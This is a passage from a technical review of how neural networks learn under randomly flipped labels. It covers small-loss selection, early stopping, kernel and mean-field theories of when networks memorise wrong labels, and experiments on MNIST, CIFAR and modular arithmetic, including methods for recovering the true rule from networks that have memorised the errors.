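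The other remedy is to keep only the examples with a small loss, assuming that their labels are probably right. At the end of Stage I, every clean example has a loss of at most log 2 and every flipped example has a loss of at least log 2, so a single threshold separates them. The loss is log 2 when the margin is zero, so this threshold keeps the examples whose labels match the model's answer. The gap between the two groups may be narrow, since a margin of 0.41 gives a loss of 0.51, compared with 0.69 at the threshold.

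A single loss threshold is less reliable when there are more classes or the flips are lopsided. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) attributes the success of small-loss selection to the correct label remaining, roughly, more common than any particular wrong one, and reports that selection can fail otherwise. The paper also finds that losses may not be comparable between examples with different observed labels, so it recommends choosing examples class by class. Within each class, it recommends ranking examples by their average loss over training, which avoids having to pick one moment for the comparison.

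The right moment to stop training early can't be calculated from the theory. The theorem gives only the order of magnitude of the first stage's length, with unspecified constants. Even that depends on σ²d, the typical squared length of the input noise, which has no obvious counterpart in real photographs. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the usual practice of tracking accuracy on held-out examples and stopping where it peaks.

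The validation labels don't have to be clean. Symmetric flips multiply the accuracy gap between two models by 1 − 2p but leave the better one ahead on average, as with Angluin and Laird's candidate rules. The peak therefore stays in the same place, although it is harder to see with a small validation set. At p = 0.1, for example, a rise in true accuracy from 90% to 99% appears as a rise from 82% to about 89%.

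Setting examples aside for validation leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) presents Label Wave, a method that uses the overall course of training, rather than a validation set, to choose when to stop.

### The two stages in experiments

Han and colleagues tested the theory on the simulated data described earlier, where p is 0.1 and n·SNR² is 20. They trained the two-layer network for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and tracked the largest signal coefficient and the largest noise coefficients. At first the signal coefficient was much larger, and accuracy on the flipped examples, measured against their wrong labels, dropped to zero. Later the noise coefficients of the flipped examples grew larger than the signal coefficient, and the network gradually fitted the wrong labels. In a second run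 without flips, the signal coefficient remained larger throughout. The theorem compares averages over neurons rather than the largest values, so the experiment does not test its exact statement. However, the events occurred in the predicted order, at a flip rate far above the proof's example values.

They then trained a VGG network, a standard and much deeper convolutional design, on real images of aeroplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, with p = 0.2. Accuracy on the flipped images again fell at first and later climbed to 100%. Test accuracy stayed below that of a matching network trained on clean labels. Runs at other flip rates showed the same fall and rise in accuracy on the flipped images.

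To see which pixels the network was using, the team applied SHAP to some of the images with flipped labels. SHAP estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. At epochs 1 and 41, the important pixels traced the wings of aeroplanes and the outlines of cars. At epochs 81 and 121, they were scattered, and many lay in the background. We would expect this if the network had begun to identify individual pictures by incidental detail. This evidence is weaker than the accuracy curves because it relies on a visual reading of selected images, and real images have no known μ and ξ to compare against.

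Han and colleagues name two main limits of their analysis. It covers only random flips, not mistakes that depend on the input, such as mislabelling animals photographed in fog. It also covers only a two-layer network, so they leave open whether the two stages persist in deeper networks with components such as residual connections, which let information skip layers.

Whether early stopping helps may depend most on the network's depth. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks of various sizes on images of 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs and 1,400 automobiles randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". In smaller and shallower networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs peaked and then declined as the network memorised the automobiles, in line with the two-layer theory. In larger, deeper convolutional and residual networks, the decline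 almost disappeared and accuracy was highest after the network had fitted every random label, so stopping earlier brought almost no benefit. The same pattern appeared when cats and dogs, rather than automobiles, had the random labels.

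## What decides how long the flips stay unfitted?

Gradient descent quickly makes changes that suit many training examples at once, but only slowly makes those that set one example apart from its neighbours. The delay before a network fits the flipped labels depends on the gap between these two speeds, both of which we can calculate for very wide networks.

### Fast and slow directions

The vector u holds the network's scores on the n training photographs, and the vector ỹ holds their observed labels. A gradient step on one photograph also moves the scores of the others. The kernel matrix H records how much they move. Its entry for two photographs is the dot product of the gradients of their scores with respect to the weights. A very wide network, suitably scaled, can fit its training data while each weight barely moves, so H stays almost constant. Theorists call this the lazy or kernel regime.

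With the squared loss, half the sum of (ỹᵢ − uᵢ)², each step changes the scores by ηH(ỹ − u). Each of H's n eigenvectors is a pattern of scores across the training set that H only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, so after t small steps about e^(−ηλt) of that error is left.

Suppose one direction has λ = 100 and another has λ = 1. By the time gradient descent has fitted 99% of the first, ηt is 0.046, and 95% of the second remains unfitted. Fitting 99% of the second takes 100 times as long.

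Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a wide enough two-layer ReLU network follows this formula closely. The proof requires at least on the order of n⁷ neurons for n training examples, or 10¹⁴ neurons for 100 examples.

They also calculated H for pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR. The true labels lay mostly along the few eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. This explains why Zhang and colleagues' networks took longer to fit random labels than true ones.

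The noise spreads evenly across the eigenvectors because the labels are flipped at random. Each observed label equals (1 − 2p) times the true label plus a random deviation with variance 4p(1 − p). Because the deviations are independent, their squared component along each eigenvector is, on average, also 4p(1 − p).

Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, use two nearly identical photographs to show why true labels behave differently from flipped ones. If the gradients for the two photographs have a cosine of 0.98, the (rescaled) eigenvalues are 1.98 for moving both scores together and 0.02 for moving them apart. If both photographs are correctly labelled as cows, gradient descent only has to move the scores together, but if one label is flipped, it only has to move them apart, which is 99 times slower. In networks trained on CIFAR-10,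 Marreddy and Liu found that the squared share of the true labels along an eigenvector shrinks roughly as λ², where λ is its eigenvalue, except for the top few eigenvectors.

Fast directions can also be spurious features. If many cow photos have grass in the background, learning to use the grass changes many scores together, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) links such shortcuts to the largest eigenvalues.

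### The delay in the worked example

For the linear model used earlier, H is the table of dot products between inputs. The shared signal adds ‖μ‖² to an entry if the two photographs belong to the same class and subtracts it otherwise. Each photograph's own noise adds about σ²d on the diagonal. The vector of true labels is therefore very nearly an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of n‖μ‖² + σ²d = 42,000. The other 99 eigenvalues average about 2,000, so gradient descent fits the signal direction about 21 times as fast as the rest. In general, the ratio is 1 + n·SNR².

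At p = 0.1, gradient descent soon brings the scores to about 0.8 for cows and −0.8 for camels, the average observed label in each class. A clean example then has an error of 0.2 and a flipped one an error of 1.8. The flipped error is nine times the clean one, the same ratio as between the loss weights at the balance point of the logistic loss.

From then on, only the slow directions have error left to remove. If they all share one eigenvalue λ, the score of a flipped example crosses zero at

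t = log(2(1 − p)) / (ηλ)

At p = 0.1, the flips stay unfitted until gradient descent has fitted 44% of the slow part, which takes about 2.7 times as long as fitting 99% of the signal. More flips shorten this time, because the logarithm falls from 0.69 for very small p to 0.59 at p = 0.1 and 0.18 at p = 0.4. More examples lengthen it relative to the time needed to fit the signal, because the ratio of speeds grows with n.

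### A guarantee for clustered data

This difference in speed also underlies one of the first proofs that early stopping protects a network from wrong labels. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) assume that the inputs are unit vectors in K clusters of similar size. Every input lies within a small distance r of its cluster's centre and has the same true class as the rest of its cluster. A class may have several clusters.

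The theorem holds if the fraction of wrong labels in each cluster is at most one eighth of the gap between the class labels. For labels of +1 and −1 the gap is 2, so up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. The wrong labels need not be random. If they are, a small cluster can exceed the limit by chance. When each label is flipped with probability p = 0.1, about 1% of clusters of 20 examples have more than five wrong labels.

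Li and colleagues train the first layer of a two-layer network with the squared loss. If the centres are distinct enough, after at most about K steps the network very probably assigns the true class to every input within r of a centre, including new inputs and the flipped training examples. The required number of neurons is between about K² and K⁴ and does not depend on the number of examples.

During those steps the weights stay near their starting values. The whole first layer moves a distance of order √K, regardless of how many neurons it has. To fit a flip, the weights have to move much farther, because the network must give very different scores to two nearly identical inputs. Li and colleagues prove that this requires the weights to move a distance of at least order 2/r. Their theorem also requires r to be at most of order 1/K², so this distance is at least of order K². With 100 clusters,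 ignoring constants, the first distance is 10 and the second is at least 10,000.

The kernel formula leads to the same conclusion. According to Arora and colleagues, the squared distance that the weights travel to fit all the labels is about the sum, over all eigenvectors, of (squared share of the labels along the eigenvector)/λ, where λ is its eigenvalue. The weights therefore travel ten times as far to fit the same share at λ = 1 as at λ = 100.

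Li and colleagues replaced half of the MNIST training labels with random digits, which makes p about 0.45. With early stopping, a four-layer network still assigned the true digit to nearly 100% of the training images. They also examined the gradient matrix for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and automobiles. The squares of its singular values are the eigenvalues of H. Only 10 to 20 singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest, so the network had few fast directions, as the theory assumes.

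Tight clusters are still a strong assumption. In the worked example, two photographs of cows have a cosine similarity of only about 0.17. The theorem doesn't apply to such data, although the eigenvalue calculation does.

### When the network learns its features

The lazy regime leaves out feature learning. H depends only on the network's random initialization, so training cannot make the network more sensitive to an animal's shape and less sensitive to everything else.

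In practice H changes, and the changes can favour the true labels. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) tracked the kernel of networks trained with heavy label noise. While test accuracy was rising, the kernel matched the clean labels of test images much better than the noisy labels of training images. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that larger learning rates shift more of the target onto the leading eigenvectors. The learning rate therefore affects which patterns are fast to learn, as well as how far each step goes.

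Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a network that can learn features. Its output is

f(x) = (1/m) · Σ aᵢ·φ(wᵢ·x)

with m neurons, a fixed curved function φ, first-layer weights wᵢ of length 1 and second-layer weights aᵢ. Training adjusts both layers by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the squared loss. The inputs are Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. The true label is a real number that depends on the input along a single direction, and each training label has added Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ.

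Flips add a random deviation to each label that is roughly equivalent to Gaussian noise, although it isn't Gaussian. At p = 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.6.

The main tool is dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for disordered magnets called spin glasses. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how the theory replaces the coupled training of millions of weights with a random process for one representative neuron, in which each step depends on the neuron's past. Montanari and Urbani simplify further by replacing the network's errors with a Gaussian process that has the same averages and correlations. They then solve the equations numerically and study them for large m. They derive this part using physicists' methods but do not prove it.

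### Why memorising takes so long in a wide network

To fit noise, the second-layer weights have to be large. A theorem by Peter Bartlett from 1996 limits how well a network of this kind can match random numbers on n examples, given the average size of its second-layer weights. It follows that fitting noise of size τ takes an average size of at least order

τ·√(n/d) = τ·√(αm), where α = n/(md)

The ratio α is the number of training examples per first-layer weight. Montanari and Urbani hold it fixed as the network grows, so a network with four times as many neurons gets four times as much data and needs second-layer weights twice as large to memorise the noise.

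A "mean-field" start gives every aᵢ the same modest value, whatever the width. The weights then have far to grow, and they grow slowly. A "lazy" start sets them at γ√m for some constant γ, which turns the factor 1/m in the output into γ/√m, the scaling that Arora and colleagues use. The theory predicts very different training for the two:

| Training time | Mean-field start | Lazy start |
|---|---|---|
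| About 1/m | Little changes | The network learns roughly the best linear approximation to the true pattern |
| About 1 | The network learns the true direction, and training and test error fall together | The network fits noise, while test error stays the same |
| Between 1 and m | Second-layer weights grow, and the gap between training and test error stays small | Little changes |
| About m | Second-layer weights reach order √m, and the network fits the noise | If γ was too small to fit the noise earlier, the weights grow until they can |

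Time here means the number of steps multiplied by a suitably scaled learning rate. With a lazy start, the network still takes m times as long to start memorising as to start learning. But by then it has learned no more than the linear part of the pattern. The rest of the true pattern then acts as extra noise, which the network fits example by example.

With a mean-field start, test error is lowest long before the network fits the noise. In one case that Montanari and Urbani solve, it falls to the lowest value any model could reach. The error rises again in the last stage of training, as the first-layer weights lose nearly all their alignment with the true direction. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning".

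Part of this has a proof. For a mean-field start and a bounded, smooth enough φ, Montanari and Urbani show that with high probability

test error − training error ≤ C·(a₀ + a₁t)²/√m

at every time t, where a₀ bounds the starting size of the second-layer weights, and C and a₁ do not depend on m. Gradient flow never raises the training error, which caps the speed of each second-layer weight, so after time t none is larger than a₀ + a₁t. Small weights in turn limit how much noise the network can fit. The bound keeps the gap small as long as t is well below m^(1/4), so overfitting can begin only at times that grow with the width.

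The guaranteed time before overfitting is much shorter than the predicted time. The guaranteed time scales as m^(1/4), which is 10 for m = 10,000 neurons, whereas the mean-field calculation predicts overfitting at a time of order 10,000. Doubling the guaranteed time requires 16 times as many neurons and, at fixed α, 16 times as much data.

### How well the predictions hold up

Montanari and Urbani compared their equations with ordinary two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. They first trained on pure noise with τ = 0.6. The second-layer weights followed the predicted curves, and the sharp drop in training error began later in wider networks. When they divided time by m and the weights by √m, the curves for different widths nearly coincided.

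They then used labels with a true pattern and set d = 200, α = 0.3 and τ = 0.3, which gives 60 training examples per neuron. Training and test error again stayed close before separating, in line with the theory. The equations themselves took too much computation to solve for networks wide enough to settle exactly how the length of the last stage depends on m.

In a separate calculation, n/d stayed fixed as the width grew, all second-layer weights were held at 1, and the labels were pure noise with τ = 1. Training error reached zero only if n/d was below a threshold, which approached about 1.18 for very wide networks. With this choice of φ, such a network therefore cannot fit much more than one noisy label per input dimension, however wide it is.

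### Where the theories disagree

| Change | Kernel calculation | Li and colleagues | Montanari and Urbani |
|---|---|---|---|
| More neurons | No effect once the network is wide enough | No effect once the network is wide enough | Delay grows in proportion to m, if the data grow too |
| Larger initial second-layer weights | Assumes the lazy scale | Assumes the lazy scale | Noise fitted much sooner, with less of the pattern learned |
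| More examples | Longer delay relative to learning, in the worked example | Same number of steps to a good model | Larger weights needed to fit the noise |
| More flips or noise | Shorter delay | Same guarantee, up to a quarter of each cluster | Larger weights needed, but they may also grow faster |

The results on width disagree partly because the amount of data differs. Montanari and Urbani find that larger networks overfit later, but their larger networks are also trained on more examples. If the ratio of examples to input dimensions, n/d, stays fixed instead, their equations suggest that learning the pattern and fitting the noise both slow down in proportion to the number of neurons, m, so the delay between them need not grow relative to the time learning takes. This brings their result closer to the kernel calculation, where extra examples lengthen the relative delay but extra neurons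 do not.

Initial scale is a more fundamental difference. The kernel results hold only because the network starts at a scale where its features hardly change, and Montanari and Urbani find that the network learns least before memorising when it starts at that scale. Early stopping yields a better model when the initial scale is small.

The theories also differ on what happens to the signal once the network has fitted the noise. In the lazy regime, whatever gradient descent has fitted along the fast directions stays fitted. In the two-stage theorem for signal-plus-noise data, the signal can weaken, but the network still classifies every clean training example correctly. Montanari and Urbani predict that a wide network loses nearly all of its alignment with the true direction. Probably none of these outcomes is universal, since even the order of events depends on the network's design. *Precise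 Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) applied dynamical mean-field theory to a simpler type of network and found qualitatively different time scales.

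## What do experiments show about the order of learning and what survives it?

When trained on images, networks usually learn the true pattern before they fit flipped labels, as the two-stage theory predicts. In modular arithmetic, they fit the flipped labels slightly before they learn the true pattern. In both settings, a network that has memorised wrong labels often still contains the true pattern, and researchers have found several ways to recover it.

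### Clean labels come first on images

Devansh Arpit and colleagues described the usual order of learning in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). Their networks reached their best validation accuracy before fitting the training data well, so the team conjectured that networks learn clean patterns first. *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* points out that this didn't explain how or why it happens. Proofs of this two-stage order came later.

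Baygorrea and Gomes timed the stages in 89 runs on MNIST. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons for 200 epochs, in batches of 256 digits. Most runs used symmetric flips. With ten classes, the true pattern can survive a flip rate well above one half. At p = 0.8, 20% of the sevens are still labeled "seven", while each wrong label appears on only about 9% of them.

| Flip rate p | Flipped digits assigned to their true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when half the flips are memorised | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
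|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 97% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 86% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 97% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 66% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 95% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 86% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 20% |

The figures are averages over ten runs. The network gave the wrong observed label to at most 3% of the flipped digits at epoch 5 and to 96 to 98% of them by epoch 200. Test accuracy had by then dropped close to 1 − p, roughly what a program would score by copying the label of the most similar training digit.

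The network took slightly longer to memorise half the flipped labels at a flip rate of p = 0.8 than at p = 0.2, whereas the kernel calculation predicts a shorter delay at the higher rate. That calculation assumes squared loss and fixed features, and neither assumption holds here.

### Which predictions failed

Before the main runs, Baygorrea and Gomes wrote down ten predictions, none of which was about the order of learning itself. Five held, four failed, and they could not test one.

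Three of the failures concern statistical complexity, a score that Baygorrea and Gomes computed from the network's predicted probabilities. The score is zero when the network assigns all ten digits equal probability or assigns one digit all of it, and positive in between. At p = 0.8, it ranked a random flipped digit above a random clean one only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing, though they had expected it to pick out flipped digits almost as well as established scores do. The epoch at which average complexity peaked also shifted when they made the probabilities sharper or softer. When they plotted training using the two quantities that make up complexity, the paths differed more between random starts than between some flip rates.

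The fourth failure concerned how much predictions vary among digits with the same observed label. Baygorrea and Gomes expected this variation to peak during memorisation, but it did so in only 55% of runs. The untested prediction applied to networks that had fitted every label, which no network with flipped labels did in the main runs.

The ordinary loss was much better at finding flipped digits. Averaged over the first 10 epochs, it ranked a flipped digit above a clean one at least 97% of the time at every flip rate in the table. Averaged over the first 50 epochs, by which time memorisation was well under way, it did so only 72% of the time at p = 0.8. Small-loss selection therefore works best early, as the theory suggests.

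Early stopping also worked, even without clean validation labels. Baygorrea and Gomes chose the stopping epoch by accuracy on 1,000 held-out digits with flipped labels, and test accuracy was at most 2 percentage points below the best epoch's. Label Wave, a stopping method that tracks how many training predictions change from one epoch to the next, was at most about 1 point below with its best settings.

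One successful prediction concerned training sets in which every label is wrong. A network trained this way scored 0.5% on new digits, far below the 10% expected from guessing. It had learned to avoid the true digit, because a label that is always wrong still rules out one digit. When Baygorrea and Gomes drew every label from all ten digits, test accuracy was 10.1%.

### Flips come first in modular arithmetic

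Liu and Lu trained networks to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. Half of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs formed the training set. Each network had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 neurons and a separate input for every possible value of each number. Flipping a label replaced the right answer with one of the 112 wrong ones.

Every training step used the whole training set. The early lead of the flipped examples was modest, but it appeared with four optimisers and was larger at low flip rates. Accuracy on new pairs improved only long after the networks had fitted the training set, a delay known as grokking.

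Liu and Lu explain the order by splitting the gradient in two. Let G_c be the sum of the loss gradients over the n_c clean examples, and G_f the sum over the n_f flipped ones. A small step then reduces the average loss in each group at a rate proportional to

- clean: (‖G_c‖² + G_c·G_f) / n_c
- flipped: (‖G_f‖² + G_c·G_f) / n_f

In Liu and Lu's experiments, G_c·G_f was negative at the start, so the two groups partly opposed each other. Both rates were still positive, and the flipped rate was higher. They attribute the higher rate to the flipped group being smaller, which gives each of its examples a larger share of the progress.

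Group size alone can't produce the difference. If all the examples' gradients had the same length and were at right angles to one another, the two rates would be equal for any n_c and n_f. The negative term also reduces the flipped rate more, because it is divided by a smaller number. For the flipped rate to be higher, the clean gradients must either cancel one another more than the flipped ones do or be shorter.

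*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper co-written by Liu and Lu, suggests that the faster start comes from "conditional label collisions", where examples that share an input number also share a label. In the full addition table, every answer appears exactly once in each row and each column. Two clean examples with the same first number therefore never have the same label, but a flipped example can have the same first number and label as a clean one.

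A linear model shows how much this matters. Suppose the score for an answer is the sum of one weight for the first number and one for the second, and all weights start at zero. The first gradient step raises an answer's score according to how often that answer appears as a label in the pair's row and column of the training set. It also subtracts the average count, which is 1/2 per answer in each row or column, because half of the table is in the training set. Leaving out the learning rate and other common factors, the average changes in score are

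- the right label of a clean example: 2 × (1 + p/2 − 1/2) = 1 + p
- the wrong label of a flipped example: 2 × (1 + 1/2 − 1/2) = 2
- the true answer to a flipped example: 2 × (p/2 − 1/2) = −(1 − p)

In the first two lines, the 1 is the example's own label. A clean example gets further support only from other labels flipped to its answer, which add p/2. A flipped example's wrong label is also the right answer to another pair in the same row, and that pair is often in the training set, so the further support averages 1/2.

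At p = 0.1, the observed label gains 2 on a flipped example and 1.1 on a clean one. The gap is 1 − p, so it is largest when flips are rare, which matches the experiments. The true answers to the flipped examples lose 0.9, so the first step moves the model away from the rule. Liu and Lu's networks are not linear, so these exact values would not carry over to them. But Wang and colleagues show that the leading terms of the early gradient come from label frequencies of this kind when the initial weights are small.

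### Does this contradict the clean-first theory?

The clean-first proofs assume that similar inputs tend to have the same true label. In the signal-plus-noise model, all cows share the vector μ, which the first gradient step already detects. In the clustered data of Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, neighbouring inputs belong to the same class. In modular addition, however, two pairs that share one number always have different answers, so the result falls outside the proofs' assumptions and does not contradict them. XOR data also lack a signal that a linear first step could find, because the label depends on a combination of two features and neither is informative alone. On such data, a network can fit every flip in a single step before it has learned the rule.

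Liu and Lu also point to full-batch training, where every step uses the whole dataset. Each flipped example then pushes the weights at every step, while small batches contain different flips each time. This may strengthen the effect, but it can't be the whole cause, because the network in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* also uses full-batch training and fits the clean examples first.

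Liu and Lu report a reversal on MNIST, which would be a more serious problem for the theory because MNIST contains ordinary images. They trained a three-layer network with full batches, so each epoch was a single step. At epoch 1 and p = 0.05, accuracy was 10.87% on digits with flipped labels, measured against those wrong labels, and 2.86% on clean digits. At p = 0.2 the figures were 10.75% and 2.89%. One epoch later, accuracy had risen to 46–48% on the clean digits and fallen to about 6% on the flipped ones.

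The epoch-1 figures are what chance would produce. A network that gets 2.86% of digits right gets the other 97.14% wrong. If each flipped label is drawn evenly from the nine wrong digits, it will match the network's wrong answer one time in nine, or for 10.8% of all digits. The network therefore did not need to fit any flips to reach 10.87%. Baygorrea and Gomes calculated the same kind of chance level for their runs, and their networks' agreement with the wrong labels was also close to it after one epoch. In modular addition, chance agreement with a wrong label is below 1%, too low to explain flipped accuracy that climbs towards 100%. The finding that networks fit flipped labels early, ahead of correct ones, is therefore well supported for modular addition but not for MNIST.

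### What memorisation does to the first layer

The order of learning affects what a network has learned by the time it memorises the flipped labels. *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs* (Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson, 2026) analyses two-layer networks and suggests that label noise at first slows the growth of the first-layer weights but hardly changes their direction. This resembles the first step of the linear model, where flips multiply the length of the signal part by 1 − 2p without changing its direction.

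Later in training, clean and flipped examples pull the weights in competing ways, affecting both their length and direction. In experiments on MNIST, these pulls could reach an equilibrium before memorisation began. The network could then memorise the flipped labels without distorting its first layer much.

This differs from the "feature unlearning" that Montanari and Urbani predict, in which the first layer of a very wide network eventually loses nearly all its alignment with the true direction. The two results need not conflict, because the prediction concerns the last stage of very long training. If the first layer does stay mostly intact, the true pattern should be recoverable from a network that has memorised the flipped labels.

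### Recovering the rule by filtering frequencies

Modular addition is a good place to test this, because researchers know what a network that has learned the rule looks like. Each hidden neuron has three lists of 113 weights: u for the first number, v for the second, and w for its effect on each possible answer. When the activation function is the square, z², and every label is right, an exact solution has the form

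u_a = λ·cos(2πωa/113 + α)
v_b = λ·cos(2πωb/113 + β)
w_c = λ·cos(2πωc/113 + α + β)

Here λ sets the size of the waves. The whole number ω is the neuron's frequency, the number of times each wave repeats across the 113 values. The phases α and β shift the waves sideways.

These waves perform addition through a trigonometric identity. Squaring u_a + v_b produces the cross term 2·u_a·v_b, which contains a wave in a + b. Multiplying that wave by w_c gives a term proportional to cos(2πω(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c equals a + b modulo 113. The other terms depend on the phases, so they can cancel across many neurons.

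Liu and Lu's main networks used ReLU, for which nobody has an exact solution. They guessed that the rule would still sit in each neuron's strongest wave, and filtered the trained networks as follows:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to a neuron's output weights w, which splits them into waves of different frequencies.
2. Find the frequency of the largest wave.
3. Keep only that frequency in w, u and v, and delete everything else.
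4. Do the same for every neuron, then test the filtered network on new pairs without further training.

Even after training with 80% wrong labels, the filtered networks reached near-perfect accuracy on new pairs. Networks built from the deleted parts still fitted many of the wrong labels but did poorly on new pairs. The original networks had therefore learned the rule, but their answers didn't show it because of the weights that fitted the flipped labels.

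The networks appear to have learned the rule before filtering, even though Liu and Lu designed the filter for periodic solutions. The filter leaves the phases unchanged, and waves with unrelated phases would not add numbers correctly. In the trained networks, the phase of w was close to the sum of the other two, as the exact solution requires, though the fit was looser at higher flip rates. Filtering also improved networks trained on entirely clean labels, so not all of the gain comes from undoing memorisation.

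Liu and Lu tried a simpler version on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, by keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output weights. Accuracy on new pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. The share of flipped examples that the network fitted fell from 100% to 36.8%, while accuracy on clean training examples fell only from 100% to 98.1%.

Filtering can recover a rule only if the network learned it during training, which depends on the training settings. Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the training labels with random numbers and varied weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. With no weight decay, the network fitted every training label but got no new pairs right. With weight decay of 0.0001, it was almost perfect on clean examples, flipped examples and new pairs. At 0.0005 it learned the rule and did not fit the flipped labels, and at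 0.001 it failed to learn.

### Why removing neurons works less well

The frequency filter relies on knowing that the solution is periodic, so Liu and Lu also tried a more general method that keeps only the neurons that help most on new pairs. They ranked neurons either by how strongly one frequency dominated a neuron's output weights or by the largest effect a neuron could have on any answer. They then kept the number of top-ranked neurons that gave the best accuracy on a clean validation set.

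Keeping only selected neurons helped, especially when few labels were flipped, but much less than the filter did. A neuron stores its dominant wave and its leftover frequencies in the same weights, so removing neurons can't delete one without the other. The rule also depends on many neurons whose unwanted terms cancel, so a smaller set may carry it out less accurately. Even when Liu and Lu filtered the selected neurons, they got a worse result than from filtering the full network.

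*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a similar overlap in models trained on reasoning tasks. The models first processed flipped examples much like clean ones, then memorised the wrong labels using the same mechanisms that let them solve new problems. If memorisation does depend on these mechanisms, removing them will probably also damage the models' ability to solve new problems.

### Reading the true class from inner layers

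There is no known formula to filter for in image networks, so Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's inner layers. They redrew 20 to 80% of the labels from all the classes, then trained several kinds of image network until the networks had fitted almost every label or reached 500 epochs.

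For each observed label, one of their probes collects an inner layer's outputs for all the training images with that label and finds the single direction that accounts for most of the outputs' squared length. It then assigns a new image to the class whose direction best matches the layer's output for that image. The probe uses the same flipped labels as the network, not the true ones.

This can work because random flips mostly average out within a class. If 80% of labels are redrawn from ten equally common classes, 28% of the images labelled "cat" are really cats, and each other class makes up only 8%. The shared direction can therefore still lean towards cats. With one direction per class, the probe also has little capacity to memorise individual images.

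Early in training, most probes became more accurate on new images, as did the network itself. Once the network started to memorise, its accuracy fell steeply, while that of probes on the best layers usually fell less and levelled off higher. A standard logistic-regression probe generally did worse, especially at high flip rates. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect this is because it minimises its loss on the flipped labels and so fits some of them too.

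They then used the probe to repair the network, replacing the final layer's weights with the probe's class directions and setting the biases to zero. This makes the network give the same answers as the probe on the last hidden layer. In most cases it improved accuracy on new images without further training. In those networks, the last hidden layer still separated the true classes, and much of the damage was in how the final layer used that information.

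The repair did not work for ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested. No probe on its later layers did better than the network itself, and the edit reduced accuracy at lower flip rates. A more flexible probe, which gives each class many directions instead of one, did well on the first layers. But at high flip rates, it beat the network's best early-stopping accuracy even when the network was untrained and all its weights were random. Those layers had not discarded much of the image, so the probe's success there is not evidence that a learned signal survived.

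Researchers also disagree about which layers memorise. *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching* calls earlier findings contradictory, and compares the layers of networks trained on noisy labels with those of networks trained on clean ones. The successful repairs show that changing the final layer can be enough to recover accuracy, but they don't show that all the memorisation happened in that layer.

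### How memorisation spreads the gradients

Fitting many unrelated wrong labels should require changes in many different directions. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measured this in the last layer of image networks. At various points in training, they computed the gradient of the loss for each training example separately and subtracted the average gradient. They then measured how the remaining variation was spread over directions. If q_k is the share of the variation along direction k, the effective rank is

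exp(−Σ q_k·log q_k)

Variation spread evenly over 50 directions gives an effective rank of 50. If one direction has 90% of the variation and another has 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4.

In a ResNet-18 trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the effective rank rose as the network began to memorise and fell once it had fitted the flipped labels. Its peak averaged 29 with clean labels, 63 at p = 0.2, 88 at p = 0.5 and 97 at p = 0.6. Part of this increase with p may come from the variety of wrong labels rather than from details of individual images. Clean examples of one class tend to push the last layer in similar directions, but with ten classes, a true class and a wrong label can combine in 90 ways.

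At the peak, Bathula and Joshi removed examples one at a time and recalculated the effective rank to see which ones affected it most. At p = 0.5, about 95 of the 100 examples with the largest effect had flipped labels, compared with 69 for a vision transformer. Clean images with a high loss had almost no effect on the rank, which suggests that the measure does not simply pick out difficult images.

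The result also held for human mistakes. In a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by people, about 40% of the labels in the sample were wrong, but 94 of the 100 examples with the largest effect were wrongly labelled. The measure is less useful for sorting a whole dataset. It ranked a random wrongly labelled example above a random clean one only 60 to 81% of the time, depending on the network and dataset, and in some settings ranking by the ordinary loss worked better.

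Effective rank often began to rise before test accuracy started to fall. With the human labels, it began 29 epochs earlier on average. However, Bathula and Joshi defined the start of the rise as the point where the rank had covered 20% of its eventual increase, which can be known only after training. They therefore do not present it as a rule for when to stop training.

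## When does fitting flipped labels spoil predictions?

A network that has memorised its flipped labels may lose a lot of accuracy on new examples, or almost none. In the MNIST runs by Baygorrea and Gomes, test accuracy fell to about 1 − p. In the linear worked example with the weaker signal, a model that had fitted about 90% of its flipped labels still classified about 99% of new photographs correctly. The loss depends mainly on how much a new input has in common with the mislabelled training inputs.

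### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

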